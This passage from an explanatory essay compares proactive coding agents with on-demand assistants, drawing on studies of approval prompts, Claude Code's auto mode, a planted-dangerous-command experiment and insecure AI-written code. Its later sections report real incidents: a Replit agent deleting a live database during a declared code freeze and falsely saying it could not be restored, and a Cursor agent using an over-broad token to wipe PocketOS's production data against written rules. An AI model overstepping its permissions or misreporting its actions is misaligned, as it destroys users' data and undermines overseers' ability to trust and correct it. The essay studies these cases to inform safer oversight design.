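| Suggestions with a preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant. The students who got frequent suggestions did better with them but mostly didn't want them, calling them distracting and annoying. This complicates Horvitz's rule, because someone has to choose the utilities, and test scores and preferences would give different ones.

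The comparison also favours the suggesting assistant because it had access to the student's code and the ordinary chat did not. One student called the ordinary chat "pretty useless" because it lacked the context of the task. An assistant that reads the code but responds only when asked might have produced part of the 12 to 18% gain, so the gain can't be credited to the unasked suggestions alone.

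In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of a coding assistant that used the same model and general instructions. The first responded only to requests. The second started conversations and edited code without being asked. The third did the same but showed what it was doing with a moving cursor and a small status bubble, and it could attach conversations to particular lines of code. Eighteen computer science students did one task with each version.

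Students did not finish significantly sooner with the versions that took the initiative. On average, a task took 16 minutes and 46 seconds. They did interpret each response faster, in about 19 or 20 seconds compared with 34.5 when they had to ask. But they felt more disrupted. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 1.56 for the version that waited, 4.61 for the one that took the initiative and 3.78 for the one that also had the cursor. Pu and colleagues say that the cursor and the attached conversations significantly lessened disruptions, but the difference between 4.61 and 3.78 was not statistically significant.

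Unlike the assistant in Chen and colleagues' study, these versions could change the student's code without approval, so the ratings combine the drawbacks of hearing an offer with those of an unwanted edit. One student recalled that the agent asked which of them should write an import statement. He said he would do it himself, but the agent replied "Great I'll do it" and wrote it. An on-demand assistant that only makes suggestions would avoid that annoyance.

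Pu and colleagues logged 398 occasions when the system took the initiative. Students engaged with 212 of them, ignored or didn't notice 138, and found 48 disruptive. If engaging meant the student wanted the help, p would be about 0.53, well above the 0.29 in the invented example. But the study counted replying to the agent's message as engagement, and people also reply to decline help.

Timing made a large difference. Students engaged about two-thirds of the time when the system sent a message after they ran a program, but they ignored about half of its messages when they had just completed a block of code. Many of those messages only acknowledged the code and asked whether the student needed more help. There were 18 disruptions while students wrote new code and only 4 while they debugged, although debugging accounted for about a quarter of all interactions.

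Pauses were a poor signal that a student needed help, because students who stopped typing were often thinking hard and preferred to try the problem themselves first. Chen and colleagues also used pauses as a trigger, yet most of their students liked the two calmer versions. A one-line summary in a side panel is probably easier to ignore than an agent that starts typing in the file.

The most realistic evidence comes from *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added a feature that makes unrequested suggestions to a code editor from JetBrains, the company that employs the two lead researchers. Fifteen professional developers used it for five days on their own work, and it made 229 offers to improve their code quality. Developers engaged with 52% of the offers made after a commit, which is when a developer saves a finished set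 of changes to the project's history. Offers made in the middle of a task did worse, and developers dismissed 62% of them. One trigger for these mid-task offers was a developer rejecting an AI edit, which seems a bad time to suggest another.

Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took 45.4 seconds to interpret a well-timed suggestion and 101.4 seconds to interpret a response they had asked for. The difference may arise because people save their harder problems for the questions they ask, and a tip about tidying up a function is simpler than an answer about why the program crashes. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that help is easier to understand when it is offered unasked.

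None of these studies compared an assistant that offers suggestions with an autonomous agent that does the whole job. The two student experiments also used older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4. Newer models can probably predict a programmer's needs better, which would raise p, but their suggestions would still interrupt her.

### Needs the user cannot name

The best argument for unasked help is that people can't ask about a problem they don't know they have. If the programmer with the online shop has never heard of the rounding problem, she has no reason to ask whether her refunds are also wrong. An assistant that acts only on request may fix her failing test and never mention the refunds.

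Some of Chen and colleagues' students said the assistant suggested things they "didn't know to ask for", such as restructuring code or correcting a spelling error. On the larger tasks, 33.3% of the programs written with suggestions included tests, compared with 13.3% of those written with ordinary chat. But the instructions had already told everyone to write tests, so here the suggestions may have worked mainly as a reminder.

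In *Position*, a conference paper on AI systems that take the initiative, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) call such gaps "unknown unknowns" and argue that a system which responds only to explicit requests is badly suited to people who can't yet say what they need. Their argument also exposes a limit of Horvitz's rule, because a system can estimate p only for a goal that its designers have thought of or its model has generated. LookOut could assign a 99% probability to an email being about a meeting and still miss that the sender was trying to resign. Kaur and colleagues reviewed the existing approaches and concluded that none fully handles unknown unknowns, though those that ask the user clarifying questions come closest.

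They borrow from research on employees to describe a zone where initiative is welcome because mistakes can still be corrected. It lies between overreach and duties with strict rules, where people shouldn't improvise. A suggestion usually falls within this zone because the user can ignore it. They don't conclude that an assistant should mention every possible gap, though. A long series of speculative warnings could overwhelm the user or distract her from what she was trying to do.

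Another argument for offering help unasked is that some people know what they need but are too busy to ask. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) points out that an assistant running on the user's own device could use its idle time to prepare help for a preoccupied user. But a preoccupied user also loses the most from an interruption. In Horvitz's terms, her hurry lowers the threshold for an offer and her concentration raises it, and the system has to guess which matters more.

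Users mostly complain about being interrupted. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) describes PEARL, an agent that helped people play a game and commented on each move. Four of the ten players disliked this, although they rarely objected to the advice itself. One said it "was telling me the answer before I asked it", which spoils the fun of a game. The paper compares the pattern to Clippy, Microsoft's old Office Assistant, which offered help based on what it inferred from people's actions in Word documents.

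Some results outside programming and games are more favourable. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) cites a study of ComPeer, a chatbot for emotional support that sometimes wrote first. Its users managed stress better and were more satisfied than users of a chatbot that only replied. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes an experiment in which a person acted as the AI and made suggestions while someone else wrote a story. The suggestions could make the writing more creative, mainly by giving the writer ideas rather than text. People looking for ideas or company may mind interruptions less than people in the middle of writing a function.

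In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman offered a way to meet needs users don't know they have without interrupting them. His laboratory plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until a decision on their treatment. The researchers took odd lines on the chart for a bug, but when they clicked on the points, they found that all these cases came from drug arrests in one county on one day. Nobody had asked about that pattern, and Shneiderman doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to look for it.

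A code editor can do something similar by marking a suspicious line for the programmer to look at when she is ready. One student in Pu and colleagues' study said a red underline would have been enough for a syntax error. Even in manual mode, LookOut could put a red check mark on its icon when it would otherwise have acted, and the user could hover over the icon to see the proposed action. Marks like these barely disturb the user when the offer is unwanted, but they are easy to miss. That is acceptable for a badly named variable, but the assistant should interrupt the programmer if the shop is about to charge customers the wrong amount.

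## How much control does the user keep?

An assistant that only makes suggestions leaves every decision to its user, while many agents choose the steps themselves and ask for approval. People seem to take much less care when approving a step than when choosing one.

### Choosing a step and approving one

Suppose the programmer with the online shop decides for herself how to fix the rounding error. She has to ask where the program should round its prices, think of options or request them, and pick one. By the end she knows why she picked it and what she turned down. If an agent takes over the job instead, she sees a command and a prompt to approve or reject it. To answer well, she has to work out what the command does, how it helps with the task, and whether there was a better way.

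A user who chooses each step has to think of it before anything happens. When she instead approves steps the assistant proposes, clicking yes lets the work continue and clicking no delays it, so yes is the easiest answer even if she hasn't read the command.

A user may also approve every step of a change without ever deciding on the change as a whole. If the agent starts converting the shop's prices to whole cents, it might ask her for approval 40 times, once for the pricing function, once for the checkout page and so on. Each edit makes sense given the edits before it, so she could approve all 40 without ever deciding that the shop should store its prices in cents. By the twentieth prompt, half of the functions use cents and half use dollars, so refusing the next edit would leave the shop in a worse state than allowing it.

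Approval prompts can still be useful, even when the user has delegated everything else. Someone who doesn't know enough to choose the steps may recognise a dangerous one, such as deleting a database, and stop it. But the prompt protects her only if she notices the danger before approving the step.

### What users of Claude Code reject

The largest public body of evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of approval prompts and rejected 3%, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The approval rate for prompts was already 93% in March, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), which attributes it to "approval fatigue", the tendency to stop paying close attention after a lot of clicking.

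People are likely to push back more on plans than on permission prompts. A plan usually comes before the work has started, so rejecting it wastes little. Users may also have a preference about what it proposes, such as whether to fix one function or rebuild the module, even if they can't read the code. Permission prompts appear in the middle of a project, and Anthropic estimates that they require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

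The 97% approval rate is not enough to show that people are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. Suppose an agent asks for permission to run 1,000 commands, 30 of which are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects exactly those 30. A reviewer who rejects 30 at random stops only about one dangerous command on average. Both approve 97% of the commands, but their catch rates, the share of the system's errors that they notice in time, are 100% and 3%.

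The 39% figure has a similar weakness. It shows that users are willing to reject plans, but Anthropic did not test how well they tell good plans from bad ones. People who look at a plan before the work starts may also be more careful than other users, or have larger tasks. And since Claude wrote the plan, the user is still approving Claude's proposal, though early enough to change the direction of the work.

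By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed almost anything, for example by permitting any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that people still saw.

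### Who makes the decisions?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks more directly at who makes the decisions, using about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. The paper distinguishes planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) from execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

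On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each message from the user led to about ten actions by Claude. Claude took about eight actions per message when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Many users of this agent therefore keep control of most of the plan, as they would with an on-demand assistant, and leave the details to the agent. Knowing the subject seems to help users get more work from each request. A message from a novice typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. The model estimated expertise from signs such as how precisely people framed their directions and what they asked Claude to verify. An expert who states exactly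 what she wants can let the agent do more per request and still make the decisions she cares about.

The 70% figure may overstate how much control users had. The study counts the choice of programming language as execution, but that choice can commit the user to maintaining code for years in a language she doesn't know. The figure also gives a trivial planning decision the same weight as one that shapes the whole project. It depends on a model's reading of the transcripts, and it leaves out sessions that run without a person present, where users presumably make fewer of the decisions.

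### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic paid for an experiment to find out whether people notice a bad step. The 1,053 participants were professional testers, hired through a research company, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran even if the tester did. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest.

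Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the dangerous command. Chance alone could move that figure by about two percentage points either way. Testers stopped the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue may explain the fall, which would fit the warning in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec that too many confirmations could train people to click yes. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why about five in six testers who met the command early missed it. Asking less often might help, but these figures give little reason to think it would be enough.

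Some testers seem to have read what they were approving. They refused the dangerous command about four and a half times as often as ordinary users refuse ordinary prompts, though the comparison is rough because it involves different people and different work.

Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing the prompts, so the company had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers were also not working on their own code or on real projects. A programmer whose own shop would go offline might read more carefully than someone paid to complete a task in a practice environment, or less carefully, because she sees such prompts every day and has never had one go wrong. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too high or too low for ordinary work.

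Simon Willison, a programmer who has long warned about the security of coding agents, wrote about the announcement in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He agreed with the announcement's main point, that asking people to click OK every few steps won't make them behave safely. He was more sceptical of Anthropic's claim that its replacement for the prompts resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, and wanted more independent confirmation.

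If the result holds up in real projects, an approval prompt gives the user much less control than it appears to. She can stop any step, but she would approve most of the dangerous ones and may get the blame for doing so.

### Watching instead of approving

A user can also let an agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people shift towards this as they gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of Claude's work), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

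Anthropic believes experienced users have changed how they supervise. Beginners who approve each step have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. Users who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt to correct the agent, so more interruptions may be a sign that they are watching.

Other explanations also fit. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction. The product asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they never liked. The increase in interruptions is also small in absolute terms, since more than 90% of turns still ran without one. The Decoder's news article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

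Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by the user's reason for interrupting. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Users in these last two groups were taking the work back, which is hard to do if they can only approve or reject a single step.

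Unlike a prompt, an interruption can come too late, because the agent may have finished the step by the time the user sees a mistake. She can usually undo a file edit but can't recall an email from a customer's inbox. In a separate sample of about a million actions taken through Anthropic's interface for developers, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. Correcting mistakes late may therefore often be good enough, but the rare irreversible actions could matter most.

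To keep control, the user also has to watch the assistant work. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to follow. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people would watch a screen that long in case something goes wrong.

Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. A question such as "Should I round the total or store prices in cents?" lets the programmer decide, but Claude wrote the options and may have left out a better one. Claude can also only ask if it recognises that the choice is hers. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop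 at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

The company concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It argues that what matters is whether a person can step in. The experiment with the planted command supports the doubts about approval, but it doesn't show that watching works better. Testing that would require planting a dangerous action while people watch an agent run and counting how many stop it in time.

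### The change of default

Until 2026, Claude Code asked by default before changing any file or running any shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative called auto mode, in which an automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. Within five months, auto mode became the default for many users.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
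|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode becomes available as an optional preview on the Team plan |
| 10 July | All Claude Code users can turn it on |
| 14 August | New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces that most Claude apps will follow on these plans the next week |

Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirmed that the August change took effect on schedule. Users who had set a different default kept it, and anyone can switch back. Companies on the Enterprise plan still had to turn the mode on in August, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems their customers depend on.

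A user who keeps the new setting can still write the request, ask for a plan, reject that plan and interrupt the work, but she can no longer refuse each step in advance. On Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles, she is less of an approver but not an observer, because she can still redirect the agent. She has lost very little if she used to click yes without reading the prompts, but the few users who read them have lost a check that worked for them, unless they notice the change and reverse it.

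The October announcement matters more for people who don't write code. A programmer can usually compare the old and new versions of a file and restore the old one. Someone who asks an agent to organise her calendar and answer her email may have no easy way to see everything it did. Anthropic says the August post's data are specifically about Claude Code, so they can't show how carefully users of Anthropic's other apps read the prompts they're shown, or how much those users lose without them.

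The new default will also make later usage figures harder to interpret. In February, someone who ran Claude without permission prompts had usually chosen to turn them off, which suggested that she trusted it. After August, the same behaviour may only mean that she never opened the settings. Companies also compete on how much their agents can finish without stopping, so users' choices may not be the only reason agents ask less often.

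### Do these figures apply to on-demand assistants?

Claude Code is an agent, and none of these studies compared it with an on-demand assistant, so any conclusions drawn from them about on-demand assistants are inferences.

The inference is partly encouraging, because people seem much more willing to object to a plan than to a single command, and an on-demand assistant leaves the plan to the user. She also asked for each proposal, or was at least doing the work it relates to, so she has something to compare it with. If our programmer asks for a line that rounds the total to two decimal places, she can see fairly quickly whether she got one. She may have less to compare an agent's command with in the middle of a long task, because she may never have asked for that step.

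But accepting a proposal is also a form of approval, and the same habits could develop. A code-completion assistant may show a programmer hundreds of suggestions a day, most of them harmless, and she may eventually start accepting them automatically. She can ignore a bad suggestion without delaying the work, which should make it easier to reject, but this doesn't make her read more carefully.

The user also keeps less control when she makes a larger request. If she asks for a whole module and receives 600 changed lines, the proposal contains dozens of choices that she has to accept or reject together unless she reviews them one by one. She still decides whether to have the module, but she has about as much control over its contents as someone who approves an agent's plan.

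A fair comparison would give two groups of programmers the same task on their own code, one group using an on-demand assistant and the other an agent, and plant the same fault in the assistant's proposal and the agent's approval prompt. Until someone runs such a test, the case for the on-demand design rests more on the choices it leaves to users than on evidence that they review its output better than an agent's.

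### Security analysts who wanted evidence

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) shows what people ask for when the system can only answer questions. It covers 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 during a trial at the cybersecurity company eSentire between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts work in a security operations centre (SOC), where they watch for signs of an attack on clients' computers and decide whether each alert is harmless or needs action. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, carried out the study with eSentire.

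GPT-4 ran in a separate browser window and had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, so it could not investigate or close an alert. The analysts decided whether to use it and what for. About 31% of their questions concerned commands, which they often pasted in with a request such as "what does this do". Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as making an incident report clearer, and 11% concerned code. Of the conversations with more than one question, 75% had only two or three.

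Only about 4% of the questions asked for what the researchers called a recommendation, meaning a verdict such as whether something was malicious. Of the 950 questions about commands, 3% asked for one, all from seven analysts. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts preferred to gather evidence and make the decision themselves. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) similarly describes the analysts as keeping the judgement calls for themselves.

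The low figure has other possible explanations. GPT-4 had no access to the logs and other alerts that an analyst would use to reach a verdict, and company rules barred staff from giving it confidential data. Analysts might have avoided asking for verdicts only because they didn't expect good ones. They might ask much more often if the system were connected to all the evidence.

Analysts could also get a judgement without asking for one. When they asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour, and many of its answers included risks and recommended next steps. An analyst who then marked the alert as an attack may have reached that conclusion herself or adopted the model's. Singh and colleagues classified the questions but didn't formally classify the answers, so the 4% counts requests for a verdict and doesn't show how often the model influenced one.

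Usage was also very uneven. One analyst wrote about 600 of the questions, and 34 of the 45 analysts fell into the group that used the system least. When the researchers excluded the heaviest users, the most common kinds of task stayed in the same order. They did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were correct or whether the analysts' decisions became faster or better. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cautions that the results come from a single organisation and do not directly measure the quality of investigations.

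Even so, the preference fits earlier studies. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reports that they consistently show security staff see AI as an aid to their work rather than something to act on its own. Alexander Feick, a vice president at eSentire, told ITPro in *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* that his team had to learn to break work into small tasks they could verify, ask for evidence and alternatives instead of conclusions, and treat the model's output as a rough draft. With each of these habits, the analyst still chooses the next step.

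Newer systems for the same job take over more of the investigation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an agent that reads an alert, searches the centre's logs, looks up suspicious addresses and files, and drafts a report for the analyst to review. Analysts could use it on real alerts during the last four months of fieldwork, and the researchers recorded whether the analysts relied on its results to close each case.

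An analyst who receives a finished report no longer has to decide which log to search first or which explanation to rule out. She can check the evidence in the report, but she may not notice evidence that the agent never looked for. If analysts accept nearly all reports, the agent may be accurate or the analysts may have stopped checking. Finding out which would require planting an error in a report.

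## What errors reach the user?

Most errors that reach the user of an on-demand assistant are in proposals she accepts without noticing the mistake. An autonomous agent can also carry out a bad step by itself, sometimes before anyone can react. Both designs can leak private data if outsiders can influence what the system reads.

### A simple model of checking

Suppose a task takes n steps and each step has a probability p of containing a serious error. Let c be the user's catch rate. An error gets through a step only if it occurs and she misses it, which has a probability of p(1 − c). If the steps are independent, the chance that no error gets through the whole task is:

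(1 − p(1 − c))^n

With an invented error rate of 2% and a task of 50 steps, the formula gives these results:

| Catch rate | Chance that no serious error gets through | Average number of errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no checking) | 36% | 1.0 |
| 13.6% | 42% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.1 |

The 13.6% is the share of testers who stopped the planted command in Anthropic's experiment. Checking at that rate hardly helps. Halving the system's error rate to 1% without any checking would help more, raising the chance of a clean result from 36% to just over 60%. For a 99% chance at the original error rate, the user would have to catch 99 of every 100 errors. Even if the user catches 90% of errors, the chance of a clean result falls from 90% at 50 steps to 67% at 200.

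Making requests one at a time doesn't change these numbers by itself. A programmer who asks for 50 small changes gives the assistant as many chances to go wrong as an agent gets in one 50-step task. But she can catch each error before it takes effect, so the benefit depends on how well she checks the changes. When an agent runs without approval prompts, its user has almost no chance of catching a step that takes effect at once, because she sees it only afterwards.

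The formula counts errors but doesn't measure how much harm they do, and one deleted database matters more than fifty clumsy variable names. Error exposure covers both how many of the system's errors can take effect before a person notices them and how much damage they can cause.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that nobody fixes an error once the user has missed it. But an agent that runs tests as it works will find some of its own mistakes. Fixing half of them in time would have the same effect as halving p.

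An agent's corrections can also go wrong. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post for the cloud company Railway, observes that a person who realises she has made a mistake will stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the model mistook the developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted everything in it to undo an earlier error.

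Errors therefore probably come in clusters. Suppose one 50-step task in ten contains ten errors and the other nine contain none. The average is still one error per task, but 90% of tasks are now clean without any checking, compared with 36% when errors are independent. When a task did go wrong, though, the user would have many more errors to deal with.

Two checks may also miss the same errors. In the planted-command experiment, Anthropic ran its automated check on the same 1,053 commands, and it blocked 937 (89%) and let 116 through. If the testers had been equally likely to stop any command, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116, but they stopped only 6. Adding a person to the automated check therefore helped less than it would have if the two had missed commands independently, presumably because some dangerous commands closely resemble harmless ones.

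The formula also leaves out mistakes in the user's plan. If the programmer with the online shop tells her assistant to round every price to a whole dollar, the shop will charge the wrong amounts even if the assistant does this flawlessly. If she makes five planning decisions, each with a 5% chance of a serious mistake, the chance that all five are sound is 77%. Even if she catches 90% of the assistant's errors, the chance that the whole job is sound falls to 70%. An agent that makes the plan can make such mistakes too, so the comparison depends partly on who plans better.

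### Why people accept bad proposals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed their GPS into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. Two academics at Wharton business school recently coined the term "cognitive surrender" for giving up control of one's thinking and adopting the AI's judgement as one's own.

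The people in the Volvo experiment had to react to a moving car. An on-demand assistant's proposal stays on the screen until the user deals with it, so she can check it for as long as she likes. But the design gives her no day-to-day incentive to check. At an error rate of 2%, a programmer who reads every suggestion carefully finds nothing seriously wrong in 49 out of 50. Skipping the check saves her time on all 50, and she may not learn about the one bad suggestion for months.

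Some errors are also much easier to catch than others. A programmer can see that her code doesn't run, and she can find a wrong total with a test. But if she asks the assistant to connect her shop to a payment service, the code may work without checking that it has reached the real service. She would have to know about that danger to look for it. Her catch rate could be close to 100% for crashes and close to zero for security faults.

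A second reviewer may help catch errors. According to The Straits Times, Amazon has reportedly said that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. A senior engineer is more likely to recognise a security fault, but she may also have more code to review than before and the same reasons to trust it as the engineer who submitted it.

### Insecure code

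Researchers have studied insecure code more than most other kinds of bad suggestion. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern to a 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues, which found security flaws in about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. The next section covers another well-known kind of bad suggestion, fabricated court citations.

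These percentages describe what the model produced from prepared prompts, not what a programmer would have accepted or how many flaws she would have written without help. Another study that Mousavi and colleagues discuss tested Copilot in situations where human programmers had introduced known vulnerabilities. Copilot reproduced those vulnerabilities only about a third of the time.

Researchers who tested assistants with people reached different conclusions about code security. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found that participants with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. But Sandoval and colleagues, who asked 58 students to write a program in C, found that an assistant increased critical security bugs by no more than about 10%. Both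 experiments used Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

In a more recent experiment, Mousavi and colleagues recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing site and gave each of them two Java tasks, one to do with GitHub Copilot and one without an AI tool. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program read the number of unread messages in a user's Gmail account, with the user's permission. Both tasks rely on security APIs, which are ready-made functions for jobs such as encryption and login. The developers could search the internet for both tasks and knew that the researchers would evaluate their code for security.

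| Result | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail programs that worked | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Fully secure programs, both tasks | None | None |
| Encrypted connections that used an outdated standard or didn't specify a safe one | 19 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Developers who recognised that their own code was insecure | 8 of 44 | 3 of 44 |

Copilot made developers far more likely to succeed at the harder task but had no significant effect on security. In the connection task, none of the 44 developers checked that the server's certificate matched the name of the server they were contacting. Without that check, an attacker could pose as the server and read the traffic.

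The developers without Copilot made nearly the same mistakes, so automation bias can't be the main explanation. Most of them probably didn't know what a secure solution required. The difference between 8 and 3 in the last row is consistent with Perry and colleagues' finding about overconfidence, but Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on these self-assessments.

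The assistant may still have increased the total risk. A program that doesn't work usually doesn't reach customers, so its security faults harm nobody. With Copilot, twice as many Gmail programs worked, and all of them were insecure.

The developers also rarely asked for help with security. Only seven mentioned it in their prompts, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two told Copilot to act as a security expert, but the code in its first answer accepted any certificate as genuine, with a note to replace that part before real use. Copilot corrected the fault when the developer asked it to double-check the code for security. The second developer asked for a security review of code that already worked and received useful advice, but did not apply it.

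Mousavi and colleagues then reopened 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to best security practices. It fixed the outdated or unspecified standard in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing server-name check in 42%. It neither fixed nor gave advice about several faults in the Gmail programs. So the assistant could have fixed some of the errors earlier, but it needed a request that most developers didn't know to make. It would have been useful for Copilot to offer a security review without being asked.

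The experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may write safer code without being asked to. It also compared coding with an assistant to coding without one. An agent might do better, because its developers could build a security review into every task, or worse, because its user might read even less of the code.

### The Replit deletion

When an agent carries out a bad step, the damage may be done before anyone can judge the result. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on code and actions, which should have prevented any change to the live system.

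The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. He recovered it himself anyway. If he had believed the agent's false report, he could have lost the data permanently. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent said.

An on-demand assistant could make the same false claim, since that error is in the text of an answer. But with an assistant that only makes proposals, the data would have been deleted only if Lemkin had accepted the command or run it himself, during a freeze that he wanted.

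Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating development databases from those used by live products and improved its rollback system. It also started work on a mode in which users could plan and chat without risking their code, which would be closer to an on-demand assistant than the autonomous agent involved in the accident.

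### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A similar accident happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, dates it to 24 April. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a problem with login credentials and deleted the company's live database.

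According to Abdelwahab, the agent found an access token on the user's computer for Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The token, a kind of digital key, gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a delete command, which Railway's system ran as it would any command with a valid token. This was overreach, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything and the request covered only the staging environment.

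The agent wiped PocketOS's database despite written rules against running destructive commands unless the user explicitly requested them. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that, according to PocketOS founder Jer Crane, Cursor's own instructions and his project's rules were both in place and both failed.

Crane was also following the agent's actions in real time, according to Adevărul's *Confesiunea unui agent AI, după ce a șters toată baza de date*, which cites The Guardian. But the deletion took nine seconds, so he would have had to notice the command, understand it and interrupt the agent within that time. The case is a warning for anyone who plans to replace approval prompts with watching, though a single accident can't show how often watching fails.

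The rental businesses lost access to recent bookings, payments and customer details, and some couldn't serve customers who had come to collect their cars. PocketOS first restored an outside backup about three months old, which took more than two days and left large gaps. Railway later recovered the rest from its own disaster backups, and Abdelwahab says the company got all its data back.

Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the model than on the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the live data and the user's backups were in the same place, so one command could erase both without confirmation. Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the route the agent used did not. Railway has since extended the delay to that route, which Tom's Hardware saw as an apparent admission of some responsibility.

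Crane and Railway each had a reason to emphasise the other's mistakes, but their accounts agree on the main facts. The agents' own explanations are weaker evidence. The Replit and Cursor agents both wrote dramatic confessions when their users asked what had happened, but a language model writes a confession the same way as any other text, and the confession may not describe what caused the action.

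A delay before deletion protects people from their own mistakes as well as from an agent's. It gives the user two days to notice a mistaken deletion, but it doesn't make errors less frequent or more likely to be caught before the command runs. Narrower access tokens also help, because an agent with a token for the staging environment alone couldn't have touched the live database.

### How often agents do serious harm

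The two accidents made the news because they were dramatic, so they are weak evidence of how often such accidents happen. Anthropic has published some figures for Claude Code, based on sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

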